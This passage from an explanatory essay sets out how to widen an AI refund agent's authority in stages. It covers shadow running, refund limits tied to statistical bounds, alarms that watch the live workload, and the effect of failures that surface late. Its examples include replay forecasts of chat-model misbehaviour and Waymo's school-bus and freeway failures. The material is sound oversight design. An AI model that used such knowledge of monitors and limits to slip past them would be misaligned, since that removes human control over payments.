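The old record is weak evidence once the agent has a payment tool and larger refunds to handle, so the shop has to collect most of its evidence in the new role. Staging lets it do this while mistakes still cost little. The agent starts with no authority to pay large refunds, and the shop raises its limit only when new results meet a bound the managers wrote down beforehand.

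### Tests and shadow running

The first tests should cover what the log lacks. Staff should run the agent on the clerks' 250 old large refunds, and should also write test claims of the kinds that are rare or missing among those 250. Because these tests are meant to find faults, engineers can repair the agent and rerun the same claims as often as they like, but after a repair only new claims can support a bound.

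The next stage is shadow running, in which a clerk still decides and pays each new large claim while the agent records its own decision. This gives the shop 48 new results a month at no risk.

The clerk's decision is sometimes wrong. If the agent and the clerks each get 0.5% of claims wrong, about half of their disagreements will come from the clerks' mistakes. A second clerk should settle each disagreement without knowing which decision came from the agent.

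Only live use can show the consequences of the agent's own actions. In shadow running, the customer replies to the clerk instead of the agent, the payment tool never times out halfway through a payment by the agent, and nobody learns which wording persuades the agent to pay.

### Replaying real traffic before a release

Engineers can get an earlier forecast by replaying old requests, as Williams and colleagues did with OpenAI's chat models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates after release. Across that release and two earlier ones, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that agreement probably reflects the large, easily predicted differences between common and rare kinds of misbehaviour.

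Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. In 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from replay had the correct direction 12 times, and predictions from a set of prompts that had caused trouble before had it seven times.

But overall, replay did about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that replay works after a sudden change in what a model can do, and the payment tool is such a change.

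Tools make replay harder for agents, because an unreleased agent can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools in sessions where OpenAI's staff had used a coding agent. A judge model then picked which session was real from pairs of one real and one imitated session. At first it picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a library of past tool responses and read-only versions of live services. The shop could give its imitating model saved replies from couriers and the state of its database when each claim arrived.

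### Limits that rise with the evidence

For large refunds, it is better for the shop to limit the size of each refund the agent can pay and keep it working in shadow on every claim it isn't allowed to pay, so that all 48 claims each month count as evidence. The common alternative is to start live use by giving the agent a small random share of the work, but this would be very slow, since 5% of 48 claims is two or three a month.

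The limit can follow from the earlier comparison with clerks, who cost $10 per large refund and get 0.5% wrong. If the agent may pay at most $L$ dollars and every mistake costs that full amount, the shop breaks even at a failure rate of

$$0.5\%+\frac{10}{L}.$$

The next table shows how many new claims would support each rate at 95% confidence.

| Limit per refund | Break-even failure rate | Claims needed with no failures | Claims needed with one failure | Time needed with no failures |
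|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5.5% | 53 | 85 | Just over 1 month |
| $1,000 | 1.5% | 199 | 315 | Just over 4 months |
| $5,000 | 0.7% | 427 | 676 | About 9 months |

These rules might then govern the agent:

- The agent may start paying refunds of up to $200 after 53 new claims in shadow without a failure, or 85 with one. It must also have passed the retests of its old tasks with the payment tool available.
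- At first it pays only a quarter of the eligible claims. Each payment waits three days, during which a clerk can cancel it.
- Ordinary code stops all payments once the day's total reaches five times the limit for a single refund.
- If the agent pays the wrong person, pays twice or skips a required inspection, it returns to shadow running immediately.
- Two lesser mistakes within a batch of 50 claims, such as wrong amounts, lower the limit by one step.
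- After a repair or a model update, the count of claims starts again from zero.

An agent that fails on 0.5% of claims would break the two-mistake rule in about 3% of batches, and one that fails on 5% would break it in about 72%. The shop can adjust the numbers, but it should do so before seeing any results.

Checking the results more than once also weakens the bound. If the managers accept either no failures in 427 claims or one in 676, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.7% has about an 8% chance of passing, rather than 5%. They can choose one of the two tests in advance, or require 97.5% confidence for each test.

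The limits can also differ by type of claim. Only about 53 of the first 427 claims would be disputed deliveries, which is just enough to justify a $200 limit for that type. The agent could be allowed to pay up to $5,000 for a full return while clerks still decided any disputed delivery above $200.

### How far a clean stage reaches

Raising limits after a clean period is common practice, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much confidence it justifies. They start from an assessor's confidence $P$ that a system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability $q$ on each use. After $n$ clean uses, the chance that the next $m$ will also be clean is at least

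$$\min_q\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^n}.$$

Taking the minimum over $q$ makes this another example of conservative Bayesian inference. The worst $q$ corresponds to a fault rare enough to have gone undetected so far but common enough to appear soon. With $P$ at 0.9, the result is about 94% when $m$ is five times $n$. Most of that confidence comes from the starting belief, which would give 90% confidence without any operation.

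This result can't be applied to the agent's ordinary mistakes, because the agent has already failed 12 times. However, Bishop and colleagues suggest that a simple safety monitor could plausibly have no faults. The shop's equivalent is the ordinary code that checks who placed the order, how much they paid and whether they have already had a refund. If engineers have good reason to be 90% confident that this code has no faults, 1,000 payments without a failure of the checks would support 94% confidence that the checks won't fail in the next 5,000.

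The calculation counts uses, so the period it covers shrinks as use grows. If a factory adds vehicles to a fleet at a constant rate, the fleet's total use grows with the square of the elapsed time $t$. When past use supports confidence in $k$ times as much again, the time covered is

$$\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t.$$

When $k$ is 5, this is about 1.45 times the elapsed period instead of five times. The next table uses a required confidence of 95%, so the starting belief must be slightly above 0.9 when $k$ is 5.

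| Starting confidence of no fault | Further use covered | Further time covered with a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 times past use | 1.45 times elapsed time |
| 82% | The same as past use | 0.41 times elapsed time |
| 50% | A fifth of past use | 0.1 times elapsed time |

A sudden expansion uses up the margin even faster. If the agent pays a quarter of the eligible claims for two months without error, it would take ten months to pay five times as many claims at that share, but only two and a half months if it paid every eligible claim.

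*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) had proposed the same reasoning as an explanation of how aircraft certification works. Test flights are far too few to support a claim about every flight an aircraft type will ever make. But they may be enough to support a claim about a small fleet's first six months, and experience from those months then supports a claim about the next six, with more aircraft.

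All of this depends on the failure probability staying the same. Bishop and colleagues state that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it may change, and they expect frequent upgrades to break that condition for cars on public roads. An assessor could still argue that each change leaves the system no worse, but would need separate evidence for that. At the shop, raising the refund limit from $200 to $1,000 brings in claims that the checks have never handled. A clean period at $200 therefore supports more refunds of up to $200, but the next limit needs separate evidence from shadow running.

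One serious failure also cancels all of the confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a good system should have no accidents, but they say the method is no longer adequate once a fleet is so large that it will eventually have an accident even if its cars are safe.

### What earlier cities predicted for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies have the most experience with widening an agent's role in stages. Waymo starts in a new city with a specialist in the car, then carries only employees with nobody at the wheel, then opens the service to the public. In Dallas, it described driverless testing on freeways as the final step before offering freeway rides.

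Waymo publishes crash rates by city, so readers can check whether the rates in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles predicted those in Austin and Atlanta, where the service opened later. The three older areas together had about 0.68 injury crashes and 0.30 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles. The table applies those rates to the miles driven in Austin and Atlanta by June 2026.

| City | Million miles | Injury crashes, predicted | Injury crashes, actual | Airbag crashes, predicted | Airbag crashes, actual |
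|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 21.1 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Every difference is small enough to be due to chance. The agreement is impressive because human drivers' rates of injury crashes differ more than threefold between the five areas. The comparison isn't a true forecast, since the rates for the older cities include miles driven after the newer ones opened, and Waymo changed its software throughout. Even so, a company that estimated Waymo's safety in Austin from crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles would have been about right.

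### What the earlier cities missed

The crash rates did not reveal a problem with school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and that, given this mileage, similar incidents had probably happened before.

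In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a new software version. Its cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking a bus and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo rolled the release out broadly in mid-September and knows of no such event before 22 September, so the early part of the rollout evidently didn't reveal the fault. If so, most of the 100 million miles were driven on versions that behaved differently.

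No collision resulted, so the problem did not appear in the crash data. Reports also depended on someone seeing the car. Education Week (2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had recorded violations, while Los Angeles had none on record. The Austin bus in a later incident carried cameras that film passing drivers, so the difference between cities may come partly from who was recording.

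Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would take about nine school weeks without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the fix had prevented at least 80% of them. But most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

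At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. A clerk who approves the agent's refunds can make the same kind of mistake, so the shop also needs to measure how often its clerks are wrong.

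A rollback can be too narrow, as Waymo's first restriction on freeway driving was. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving in that city. On 18 May, seven cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere the next day, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The first restriction had covered only the city where the failure happened, although cars elsewhere were doing the same kind of task. If the shop's agent skips an inspection on a full return, the shop should suspend every class of refund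 that requires an inspection.

### When many requests arrive together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company set up these checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In the December cut, the requests came faster than people could answer them.

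Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems for the first few hours. Requests began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more for which they needed outside help, though some were unrelated to dark traffic lights. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

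According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis also blocked others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately. A small fleet would rarely have this problem, so a clean record from an early stage is little evidence that a larger fleet will avoid it.

The shop depends on its clerks in much the same way. Suppose the agent normally handles 100 requests a day and asks a clerk about two of them. If a courier's failure brings 1,000 requests in an afternoon and the agent asks about a fifth of them, the clerks face 200 questions, or ten hours of work at three minutes each. Before expanding the agent's role, the shop should simulate such an afternoon and decide what the agent does when nobody answers. Holding the refund and telling the customer would be a sensible default. The shop should also check that enough clerks remain to take the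 work back if it has to suspend the agent.

### Watching the live profile

Once the agent is live, the shop should keep comparing its work with the forecast operational profile. If the agent handles 500 tasks a week and 24% are forecast to be small refunds, the expected count is 120, and an alarm set three standard errors above that would sound at about 149. With four task classes, this rule would give a false alarm roughly once every two years.

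A weekly alarm misses slow changes. If refunds rose to 27% of tasks, a typical week would bring 135, well below the alarm threshold. But over ten weeks the shop would have 1,350 refunds instead of 1,200, a gap of about five standard errors. Staff should therefore set an alarm on running totals too. When either alarm sounds, they can put the new shares into the formula for the overall failure rate and check whether the result is still acceptable.

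Some changes should trigger an alarm within minutes. After the power cut, Waymo added internal alerts for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic lights. The shop could likewise track how often the agent asks clerks questions, since the number may rise before any refund goes wrong.

Tasks of an unfamiliar kind are harder to count because nobody has listed them, but a rule that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's can estimate how often they will appear. The chance that the next task is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks so far. If staff label the reason for each of 250 large claims and five reasons appear only once, about 2% of new claims will have a reason that isn't on the list, or one a month at the current volume. Those claims should go to a clerk, and if they become more frequent, the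 agent's role has changed.

### Failures that appear late or never

People often give an agent more freedom informally, as experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent do. This can work when the user sees a mistake in time to undo it, but a fraudulent refund claim may look normal until a bank disputes the payment weeks later.

Such delays can make a stage look more reliable than it was. Suppose wrong refunds come to light after 45 days on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. At the end of a 30-day stage, the shop would know about only 27% of the stage's mistakes. A true failure rate of 3.7% would look like 1%, and the managers might raise the limit before most of the complaints arrived. The shop should count a refund as a success only after enough time has passed for most problems to surface, even if this delays the next stage by months.

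Waiting doesn't help with mistakes that nobody reports, such as overpayments. If only a fraction $v$ of failures is detected, $n$ apparently clean claims support an upper bound on the failure rate of about $3/(vn)$ instead of $3/n$. The shop can estimate $v$ for its own reviewers by planting 20 wrong refunds among the payments they check during the three-day hold. If they catch 14, $v$ is about 0.7, and the requirement for the $5,000 limit rises from 427 clean claims to about 610. With only 20 planted refunds, the true fraction could easily be as low as a half, which would raise the requirement to about 850.

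Reviewers can catch only the errors that show up in the records. They can check a refund against the price paid, but they may be unable to tell whether a parcel went missing. A low count of known failures on disputed deliveries is therefore weak evidence of the agent's reliability at any stage, and clerks should keep handling the expensive disputes until the shop has a better way to find out what happened.
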